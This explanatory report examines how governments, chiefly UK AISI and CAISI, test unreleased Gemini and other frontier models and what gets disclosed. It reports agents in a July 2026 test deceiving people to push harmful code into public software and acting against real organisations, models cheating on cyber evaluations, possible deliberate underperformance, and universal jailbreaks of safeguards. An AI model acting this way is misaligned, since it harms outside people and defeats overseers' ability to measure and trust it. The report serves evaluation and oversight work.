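Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Export controls normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, but these forced the models off the market altogether. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, though it had wanted a general release. In July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

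The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from these events that the framework is voluntary in name only, because any developer that refuses a request now knows what the government did to Anthropic. The think tank, a critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it objects to a president using such power without clear rules, and it wants Congress to pass a law providing for temporary restrictions on models, with review by the courts. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, made a similar complaint to Nolan about a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

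The order's ban on licensing applies only to the order's own testing provisions, so the government keeps its powers under other laws, such as export controls. WilmerHale is therefore right that developers control their launches under the order, but this gives them limited reassurance in practice.

There is no public evidence that the government has threatened Google in this way. Anthropic was also a special case because it was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. But Google's lawyers and executives could hardly have ignored the summer's events when deciding whether to take part. The pressure is less likely to explain the CAISI agreement, because Google signed it more than a month before the export controls.

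### CAISI and the National Security Agency

When CAISI announced the May agreements, it was officially industry's main point of contact for testing. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told Nextgov/FCW that the announcement confirmed CAISI was the right place for this work. Four weeks later Trump signed an order that did not mention CAISI, an absence that Ilona Cohen, a former Obama administration lawyer, told Axios was "hard to ignore." The order gives CAISI's parent agency, NIST, only a consulting role and leaves the decision about covered models to the NSA's director.

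The NSA already had a part in testing AI models through the TRAINS Taskforce, which let its experts join CAISI's evaluations. But who makes the important decisions has changed, and the NSA now leads the classified assessment of hacking ability. CAISI's official remit is still to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead "unclassified evaluations" of dangers such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the name the administration gave CAISI in autumn 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, expects that assessments under the order may build on CAISI's work.

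Google could therefore face two reviews of the same model. CAISI might test a new Gemini model for biological dangers under the May agreement while the NSA measures its hacking ability under the framework. Neither the government nor Google has explained whether one submission covers both reviews, or which agency's view prevails if they disagree.

The two bodies also differ in how much they tell the public. In June administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A senator wrote to the White House about the reports on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). CAISI did publish an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out two weeks after the order. But by November it had stopped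 making its research public, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The same story describes a small and unstable institute. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. In April the government appointed Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, as director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, who announced the Google agreement, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

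In October the administration also planned to transfer three senior CAISI staff to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. About six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited both men to help run CAISI. If so, the White House was already involved in CAISI around the time Google signed.

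Some critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. The change could therefore make a bad test result for a Google model easier to suppress, or harder to ignore. Without the text of Google's agreement, outsiders cannot tell which officials may see its unreleased models.

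## How does a government institute test an unreleased model?

From 10 to 13 November 2026, UK AISI tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra that was not yet on sale. The model had to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute had built to follow good security practice. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that it got in on all 12 attempts. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage.

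A government institute testing a Google model would have to decide which version to examine, which safeguards to turn off, how long to let the model work and what tasks to set. Each decision affects how dangerous the model appears.

### Which version the testers get

UK AISI said in October 2024 that it had spent its first year concentrating on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing models. The company developing a model decides which version to give AISI.

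A late version of a model is closest to what the public will use, but testing it leaves the company little time to fix problems. If Google finished the main training of a new Gemini in March and planned to release it in June, testers who received the March version might miss skills the model gained later, though Google would have three months to act on their findings.

The test of GPT-6.2 Astra came late. OpenAI launched the model in mid-November, within days of the last run.

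Some dangers arise before anyone tests a nearly finished model. AISI warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their systems.

### Turning off the safeguards

When a model refuses a request through an ordinary account, testers learn little about what it could do, so the company has to reduce the safeguards. One way is to switch off the model's classifiers, which are separate programs that filter requests and answers. UK AISI routinely runs its cyber tests this way. But the model keeps its refusal training, so it may still decline a task or stop halfway.

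Testers learn the most from a "helpful-only" model, which the company trained to follow instructions and never refuse. Suppose a model solves 5 out of 100 hacking tasks through an ordinary account, 40 with the classifiers off and 60 in its helpful-only version. Only the last score comes close to measuring the model's ability. That ability also matters if someone steals the model. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that basic techniques can cheaply remove refusal training from models whose weights are public, and a thief could use the same techniques on stolen weights.

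UK AISI's experts test the safeguards by attacking the normal version of the model and looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request. In two tests six months apart, both on requests for help with biological weapons, they broke the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. Breaking the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours and a new attack.

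By then, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. It also found that safeguards were much weaker outside biology, and that some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. More capable models were hardly better protected. In data from a public hacking competition, differences in capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The institute attributed the strength of safeguards mainly to the effort a company puts into them. If that is right, a government can learn about the company as well as the model by testing the model's safeguards.

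### How long the model may work

GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours to finish Zero Energy. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, also succeeded in every completed run, but its median time was 42.6 hours. If the testers had stopped each run after a day, they would have counted at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes as failures.

Testers also have limited money. Each token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, takes computing power, so testers usually cap the number of tokens. In 2026 AISI reported that raising these caps changes both the measured ability of AI agents and how fast the field seems to be advancing.

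To test a model as an agent, testers connect it to a scaffold, the software that lets it run commands, keep notes and divide a long job into steps. UK AISI once spent two weeks improving the scaffold for a leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold also needed only about 13 per cent as many tokens as an unoptimised one to reach the same performance. An institute that receives a new model four days before launch has no time for this work, so it has to rely on its existing tools, which may not suit the model.

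An early example is the joint pre-deployment test of OpenAI's o1 that the two institutes published in December 2024. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, they found cyber risks similar to those of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but o1 had unusual problems with reliability and using tools. Such problems make it hard to know how much of a low score comes from the model's limits and how much from a poor fit with the testers' software.

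Testers also have to repeat each task, because a model can fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of completing an attack on each attempt, testers will miss this ability about 73 per cent of the time with three attempts and about 35 per cent of the time with ten.

### Building and scoring a hacking test

The joint UK AISI and CAISI assessment of Kimi K3, which CAISI (2026) published in July, shows how the institutes score hacking tests. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was already available online, so this was not a pre-deployment test. The testers compared it with leading American models whose outer safeguards they had disabled.

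One part of the assessment measured only how well the model could turn software flaws into working attacks. It used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. A model gets credit for intermediate steps, such as making the software crash, and the hardest step is running the attacker's own code on the target. Kimi K3 never completed that step, while the strongest models completed it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

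CAISI normally combines scores from several tests on one scale, using a method adapted from school examinations that accounts for how hard each question is. A model with a 400-point lead over another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model has a 50 per cent chance, the stronger one has about a 91 per cent chance. Kimi K3's position on the scale was less certain than the other models' because it was based on ExploitBench alone. The way Kimi K3 was hosted limited which tests the institutes could run.

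The other part of the assessment was a cyber range, a simulated network in which an agent must carry out a whole attack by itself. The Last Ones, built by UK AISI, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Testers count the steps a model completes, so they can measure partial progress. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, within a limit of 100 million tokens. The strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average.

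UK AISI also uses shorter tasks at four levels of difficulty, defined by how much experience a person would need. In its 2025 report, the best models completed half of the apprentice-level tasks, up from less than 9 per cent in late 2023. One model also completed a task that normally requires more than ten years' experience, which no model had done before. Those scores are now far out of date. The comparison with people is rough, because the institute based the length of its tasks on experts' estimates.

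In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. By late July, four publicly released closed models had also done so. UK AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which took five months to build with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no deliberate way in, so the models had to find a route the designers had not planned. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers only OpenAI's models, though the institute expects to test other laboratories' models.

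### What success and failure show

A success proves that a model has at least the ability the task required. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), such results establish a "lower bound" on a model's capabilities. A failure is much harder to interpret. The model may lack the skill, but it may also have run out of time, had poor tools or refused to try. It could even have underperformed on purpose, which is a matter for misalignment tests.

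If testers have a late version of Gemini for four days with every safeguard switched on, and it fails to break into their network, they learn little about how dangerous it could be. The same failure by a helpful-only model after weeks of testing would be much more reassuring.

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in practice. The Last Ones has no defenders and does not penalize an agent for setting off alarms. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that nobody was defending Zero Energy either, and that an error in its setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that finds a shortcut to the answer can score higher than its hacking skill warrants. The lower bound therefore applies to what the model can do under test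 conditions. It does not mean that anyone with an ordinary account could break into a well-defended company.

### Biology and chemistry

Following a model's instructions for making a real weapon would be dangerous and illegal, so testers measure the skills a weapon-maker would need. UK AISI's 2025 report describes three levels of test, each more realistic and more expensive than the last.

Written questions are the cheapest test. The institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry, about tasks such as designing an experiment or interpreting results. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. The best models scored up to 60 per cent higher than these experts, or about 61 per cent in biology. The questions test knowledge, but they don't show whether a model can guide a beginner through a laboratory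 procedure.

The institute therefore also asked models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. AI graders scored each one out of ten, and a score below five meant that the protocol lacked something essential. To check the scores, people followed some of the protocols in a laboratory. Models first produced workable protocols in late 2024. AI grading is a weak point because the graders can make mistakes, and the institute is researching their reliability.

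The most useful evidence comes from comparing people with and without the model's help. In one study, the odds of a non-expert writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high with a leading AI model as with the internet alone. The true figure probably lay between 2.8 and 7.9. If one in five of the internet group had succeeded, for example, slightly more than half of the AI group would have. In other internal studies, beginners with access to a model succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks. Those results are closer to what a government needs to know, which is how much a model would add to what a criminal could already do.

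Such studies need volunteers, laboratory space and months of work, so an institute can hardly repeat them for every new model in the week before its launch. It can instead run the written questions quickly and use the older studies to interpret the scores. But if new models help beginners in ways that the written questions miss, the institute will underestimate that help.

### Who receives the results

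The testers report their findings to the company, which decides how to respond. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-deployment tests. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking under its own standard, and launched it. UK AISI later reported that its results supported the rating.

The public learns much less. UK AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. In the 2025 report, it kept the details of its most dangerous tasks secret, pooled the results of many tests and explicitly avoided comparing developers, so customers and lawmakers cannot tell whether the safeguards that failed in 10 minutes belonged to a Gemini model or a rival's. Companies may cooperate more readily when they know a bad result will not be published under their name, but anonymity also removes one of the main reasons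 to fear a bad result.

UK AISI sometimes publishes uncomfortable findings and names those involved, as it did after the incident in its own tests in July. Nothing public about Google's two agreements shows who may publish results, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google could block publication of a damaging one.

### When a test reached the real world

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into publicly used software and deceived people to get it approved, but a human reviewer refused it. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm, though it said harm was only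 narrowly avoided in several cases.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. No agent broke out of the test environment, because the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access. The testers had also switched off the companies' classifiers. Both choices make a test more informative, since real attackers have internet access and may get past the classifiers with a jailbreak, but together they put very capable agents online with few restrictions.

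The testers had made mistakes too. In some runs, faulty instructions led agents to believe that the task had no solution within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. The testers had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and no one was monitoring the runs live. The institute's security staff noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and contained it within about an hour. The institute conceded that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered soon enough as models improved.

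UK AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. By then it had restricted internet access, begun to monitor evaluations as they run and changed how it designs them. During the pause, companies could not get the institute's most demanding hacking tests before a launch.

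The incident gives companies a legitimate reason to be careful about access. A helpful-only Gemini would be dangerous in the hands of a careless tester, and Google could reasonably ask how the institute would contain it. The institute's openness about its mistakes and its decision to stop testing should make it easier to trust. But a company could also use the same concern as an excuse to avoid scrutiny.

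### Too few people, too little time

UK AISI pays less than the private companies it competes with for staff, and its staff have to write new tests faster than models learn to solve the old ones. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of the Zero Energy range, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Building a range costs more than running it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attempt cost $168 in model usage, while building a range takes months of expert work, and by the time it is finished it may no longer separate strong models from stronger ones.

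In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, said that the speed of the technology compared with that of governments kept her up at night. CAISI has the same problem and far less money. More notice from companies would help both institutes, because a tester who knows in August that a new Gemini is coming in November can prepare the scaffold and hire biologists. This is one reason it matters that Google's British agreement has no commitment on timing.

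### Keeping both sides' secrets

Testers and companies both have information to protect. Testers keep their questions secret because the questions may be classified, and because Google's staff could use them, deliberately or by accident, to train Gemini to score well. Google does not want to hand over the weights of a model that was very expensive to train, because anyone who obtained them could run the model without paying or remove its safeguards.

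Testers usually send their questions to the model on the company's computers and rely on the company's promise not to keep them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) mentions contracts and "zero-logging protocols", under which the company does not store the questions, as Google's earlier methods of protecting them. Testers cannot easily check whether a company keeps such a promise, so they take the risk that it does not.

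On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot that put a Gemini model and the testers' questions inside an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that other users and even the computer's operator should not be able to read. Each side could check cryptographic evidence that the enclave was protecting its material. PySyft, a program from the non-profit OpenMined, managed the process in which each side submitted its material and approved the code that would run. The testers never saw the model's weights, and Google never saw the questions or the answers.

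AVERI, a non-profit that works on independent auditing of AI companies, ran the first test, using unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran another with its own questions. Both tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Anthropic and UK AISI had tried a similar arrangement in 2024, but only with public material, including the 2019 model GPT-2. The new pilot was the first to protect confidential material on both sides.

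The pilot's achievement was to show that the method works for a commercial model. OpenMined has a stake in the result because it makes the software and once received funding from Google. It credits the company's security, legal and engineering staff with serious work on the pilot. The company could have found an easier project if it had wanted only good publicity.

But Google risked little by testing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, because it was the smallest model in a family that Google had released in 2025. The pilot tested the model with sets of questions. A cyber range, where an agent works for hours across many machines, would probably be harder to run inside an enclave. The enclave also ran on Google's own cloud. The cryptographic evidence is meant to remove the need to trust the operator, but a security service might still prefer a computer that Google does not own.

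Complete secrecy also makes weaknesses harder to fix. If Google cannot see the questions or the answers, it cannot learn how a tester got past its safeguards unless the tester explains. When a test aims to fix weaknesses, the two sides will still have to share some of what they find. Double-blind testing is more useful for measuring a dangerous ability with secret questions. UK AISI and CAISI do this work, but Google's pilot did not attempt it, and neither institute took part in the pilot.

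## Which Gemini models have governments tested, and what was published?

Governments have had access to several Gemini models, in some cases before release, but neither UK AISI nor CAISI appears to have published results for a named Gemini model. Google DeepMind has sometimes confirmed that a government tested a model, without describing what the testers did or found.

In the table, "none known" means that no public statement links a government tester to the model, though a test may still have taken place.

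| Model | Public release | Government tester | Access before release | What outsiders tested | What Google published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models before Gemini 2.5 | From December 2023 | UK AISI, for some models | Reported, without naming models | Not disclosed | Model cards |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025, as "experimental" | UK AISI, confirmed in August 2025 | Unclear | Weapons, hacking, autonomy and social harms (unnamed testers) | Short model card after three weeks, longer report in late June |
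| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Very probably UK AISI | Very probably | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, sabotage and deception (mostly unnamed testers) | Model card and safety report at launch |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | None known | Not known | Not known | Model card |
| Gemini 3.5 to 3.8 Flash | May to September 2026 | None known | Not known | Not known | Model cards |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 (limited), 13 October (wider) | US government, agency not stated | Yes, before the wider release | Weapons, hacking and manipulation | Safety report of more than 90 pages |
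| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | None known | Not known | Not known | No separate model card by late November |

### The first Gemini models

Google released the first Gemini model in December 2023, a month after the British government founded its institute. In the Fortune article *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported that Google had given the institute earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate. They did not specify which generations, or whether the institute received them before their public release.

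CEPA, a think tank in Washington, was more definite about timing, listing Google DeepMind with OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as companies that had agreements with the institute and had shared frontier models for evaluation before deployment. It attributed the companies' trust in the institute partly to its hiring of staff from DeepMind and other leading laboratories. It also reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. If CEPA is right about both the sharing and the gaps, the institute found serious weaknesses in an early Gemini model, but the public has never learned which model or what the weaknesses were.

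The AI Security Institute published its first test results in May 2024. The tests covered models that were already public, so the results would not show that Google had given the institute early access, even if a Gemini model was among them.

### Five months to name a tester

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It published no model card, a document describing how a company built and tested a model. On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model internally before release and that a safety report was "forthcoming".

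The next day, Google's head of product for Gemini explained the gap to TechCrunch by saying that the company considered the release "experimental", according to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. Google had used the same label for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which never progressed beyond an experimental release and has no entry in *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's list of these documents.

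Fortune also asked whether Google had submitted Gemini 2.5 Pro to the British or American institute. Nolan and Kahn reported on 9 April that the spokesperson's statement did not address the question. They thought this silence might break Google's commitment, made at the Seoul summit, to explain how, if at all, governments take part in assessing its models.

The six-page model card appeared on 16 April, when Google moved the model from "experimental" to "preview". According to PauseAI, it did not mention external testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without identifying them.

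Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Fortune that the card might be thin because Google had not finished its safety testing before releasing the model, or because it had finished but adopted a policy of holding back results until the model was available to all its users. The second explanation fits the 9 May version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in which the company promised one detailed technical report per model family, after the 2.5 series became generally available. Google published a longer report in late June.

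This policy might be reasonable for a small trial, but anyone could use Gemini 2.5 Pro from March, about three weeks before Google published any safety document about it. Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without added protection, and lower "alert thresholds", which indicate that a model may soon reach those levels. Google later reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first of its models to reach the alert threshold for hacking, although it had not reached the critical level.

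In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments and asked it to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It also at last named a government tester, saying that its models undergo checks "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception".

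The Seoul text supports part of Google's defence, because it lets a company withhold commercially sensitive details and does not require a safety report on launch day. Google's August statement also told the public that a government had been involved, but it came five months after the release and more than four months after a journalist had asked directly. Naming the U.K. AISI in April seems unlikely to have revealed a commercial secret.

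Google did not say in its reply when the institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the date is still not public. The company described the checks as part of its "development process", which suggests that they came before release, but the phrase could also cover a test in May if development continued through the experimental, preview and final versions.

The later date is more plausible given a December 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, of what those companies disclose about outside testing. The institute recorded that the highest level of access Google gave any external evaluator was to "Gemini 2.5 Pro (Preview 05-06)", a version from 6 May, about six weeks after the model's first public release. It also recorded that one evaluator had between three and five weeks of continuous access "pre-deployment". These entries are consistent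 if Google counts a model as deployed only once it is generally available. However, they may not describe UK AISI, since the institute lists Google's testers as civil society and commercial organisations, which Google pays for their time.

Google released a stronger variant, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, in August 2025. Google at first could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. A government's view would have been more useful on this model than on any other Gemini 2.5 model, given what governments know about such weapons. Google's statement about "Gemini 2.5" later that month may have covered Deep Think but did not mention it separately.

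### Gemini 3 Pro

Google released its next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025 with a model card and a separate safety report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The report contains more about outside testing than Google had published at the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it does not name the testers when describing their work.

For chemical and biological weapons, testers acted out scenarios of a person seeking the model's help. They found it could save time for someone with technical training. It gave people with less training little help and sometimes set them back, because its answers lacked detail and added little to open sources. Others tested radiological and nuclear risks and rated the model's potential for misuse "moderate", the second of four levels, the highest of which is "catastrophic". Google concluded that the answers were still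 too incomplete to help an attacker significantly.

The testers who assessed hacking ability found that the model did some well-defined tasks faster than people but struggled with hard ones. Google's own results were similar. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in an older set, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, but none of 13 new challenges that simulate a whole attack. In two of the 11 successes, the model took a shortcut the designers had not intended, but Google's experts counted them because they judged that the model could probably have succeeded without it.

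Another group sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found that overtly harmful answers were rare. Outside testers also looked for sabotage and deception, which are relevant to misalignment.

There are reasons to be cautious about all of these results. The testers worked on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, and Google relied on its own capability tests to decide that the final version was not materially different. Google also summarised the testers' findings itself, reporting that they were consistent with its internal results and confirmed "the effectiveness of the current approach". Outsiders cannot check that summary against the testers' own reports, and they don't know whom to ask because it doesn't name the testers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in his newsletter thezvi, welcomed the prompt publication but was disappointed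 at how little Google had disclosed about the testers.

A month later, Isaac and Larter named Vaultis, Apollo Research and Dreadnode among the outside testers of the company's models, including Gemini 3, but did not say which models each had tested. In the same post they called Gemini 3 the company's most intelligent model to date. Together with their claim that UK AISI tests Google's "most capable models", this strongly implies that the institute tested Gemini 3.

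In January 2026, a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI the same pre-release access that Google DeepMind had provided for Gemini 3. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on which models it tests or can access, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He neither confirmed nor disputed that Google DeepMind had provided this access.

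UK AISI therefore very probably had Gemini 3 Pro before the public did. Nothing published shows how long it had the model, what it tested, or whether Google removed the safeguards. Google has also not attributed any change in the model to the institute's work.

### From Gemini 3.1 Pro to a flagship that never came out

Google's list of model cards dates the Gemini 3.1 Pro card to 19 February 2026, two months after the UK memorandum promised "priority technical access". No known public statement by Google or either institute mentions a government test of this model.

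Google may have a defensible reason for that. Under its own rules, it fully assesses the first release of a new frontier model, but reassesses a later version only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. If Google applies the same rule when it offers models to governments, a modest update might not go to UK AISI at all. The rule would be weak because Google alone would decide which updates count as modest.

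Between May and early September 2026, Google published model cards for four smaller and cheaper models, Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash. The first came two weeks after CAISI announced its agreement with Google DeepMind, so CAISI could have tested all four before their release. Google has not said publicly whether it considered them frontier models, and so covered by the agreement.

Google had planned something larger. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in May that the next major model would arrive in June. Mills (2026) reports in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that this model, which many people expected to be Gemini 3.5 Pro, never came out. Axios had earlier reported that poor morale at Google DeepMind partly caused the delay. There is no sign that a government test contributed. But if Google did give UK AISI or CAISI an early version, neither has any reason to mention the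 test now, and any record that starts from released models would omit it.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, nearly a year after Gemini 3. It gave the model only to a vetted group of cybersecurity defenders and promised to expand access, starting with paying subscribers, after more testing. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach".

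The public evidence of US government access is clearest for this Gemini model. Mills reported that Google was taking part in the government's voluntary pre-release process. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, an AFP story in Hürriyet Daily News, reported that Google was voluntarily giving the US government early access.

Neither report identifies the agency or gives a starting date. The agency could be the NSA under the June executive order, CAISI under its own agreement, or both. Officials may have had Argon for as long as the 30 days the order allows, but AFP's wording would also fit if they received it at the same time as the cybersecurity defenders, ahead of only the general public.

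Google's staff had the model well before that. Tulsee Doshi, head of Gemini products at Google DeepMind, told Mills that employees had put Argon "through its paces in recent weeks" and that many relied on it for their hardest coding and research problems. If the reported limits on employees' access during a government review apply to a company's own staff, they do not seem to have kept Google's engineers from Argon for long.

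UK AISI had much less opportunity to test Argon early. The limited release came one day before the institute announced that it could resume most of the testing it had paused after its July incident. The release also fell within the 17 days of the White House's request that American tests come before British ones, though Google is not known to have received that request. On 12 October, the British government announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models, but did not name any. Google released Argon more widely the next day. The institute may have tested the model in biology or chemistry earlier, since the pause covered only the riskiest hacking tests, but it probably had little time to run its most demanding exercises before 13 October.

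### What Google published about Argon

On the day of the wider release, Google updated Argon's model card and published a post on the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The fullest account is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, which is dated October 2026 and is more than 90 pages long. The public received it much sooner than the equivalent report for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

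The report has a general section on independent external safety testing and separate sections on external tests in three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; and harmful manipulation. Each section is about a page at most, while Google's own assessment of whether the model had reached its critical level for manipulation takes up more than ten. Short sections don't necessarily mean the tests were short, but they leave little space to describe the testers' methods, the version they used, and any disagreement with Google.

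The headings do not name UK AISI, CAISI or any other tester, but they separate "Independent External Safety Testing" from "Working with Other Third Parties". The first may cover firms that Google commissions, and the second may cover bodies that it does not pay, which would include a government institute.

There is no public evidence that a government's findings changed the release of Argon. Google presented the staged launch as its own response to the model's abilities, and said it would gather feedback from testers before making the model widely available. The launch did restrict a product that Google badly needed after a year without a flagship, but similar restrictions were already common. Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview to trusted organisations in April, and the June order describes a stage in which only trusted partners have a model.

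On the day of the announcement, Bloomberg reported that some Google employees had found Argon's performance lacking in internal tests. Google told Bloomberg that this was inaccurate. If the employees were right, Google may also have had a commercial motive for taking a few extra weeks at the start.

The wider release came only 13 days after the limited one. If government testers found serious problems in that time, Google either fixed them quickly or released the model more widely anyway. A larger change, such as cancelling a model, would have been easier to see. According to Mills, OpenAI said shortly before Argon's launch that it was scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra because of security issues. Nobody has publicly attributed that decision to a government test.

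Google has since released Gemini 4 Carbon. In late November, its list of model cards had no separate entry for Carbon, and no government test of the model is publicly known. Argon's card or report may be meant to cover Carbon as part of the same family. If it is, Google should say so, because readers can't tell whether outside testers ever had access to Carbon.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

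The Future of Life Institute's comparison covered the companies' leading models in autumn 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro for Google. OpenAI reported what both government institutes had tested in GPT-5. CAISI examined its abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, along with its safeguards. UK AISI covered the same fields and tried to break the safeguards. OpenAI also named seven other outside testers, including METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems can work alone.

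Anthropic named UK AISI as a tester of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It said the institute received an early version on 22 September 2025 and looked for signs of misalignment, such as attempts by the model to preserve itself. The comparison lists no named tester for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Google had by then told Fortune that UK AISI checked its models, including Gemini 2.5.

A date like Anthropic's is particularly useful because anyone can compare it with the launch date and work out how much time the institute had. Google has not published such a date for any Gemini model.

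The longest continuous access Google gave an outside tester before deployment was between three and five weeks, compared with between two and three weeks for OpenAI. This comparison depends on what Google means by deployment, which is also why the Gemini 2.5 Pro timeline is unclear. Google did not record the testers' questions or the model's answers unless the two sides had agreed to share them.

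OpenAI gave outside testers deeper access than Google did. At least one tester used a helpful-only version of GPT-5, while Google switched off the filters around Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not provide a version without refusal training. This comparison groups all outside testers together, so UK AISI may have had better access to Gemini than it suggests.

OpenAI's openness also has limits. Its outside tests finished only after it had deployed the model widely among its own staff. Testers who worked on GPT-5 before its release needed OpenAI's approval to publish, and the company had the final say on what its safety document included about their work.

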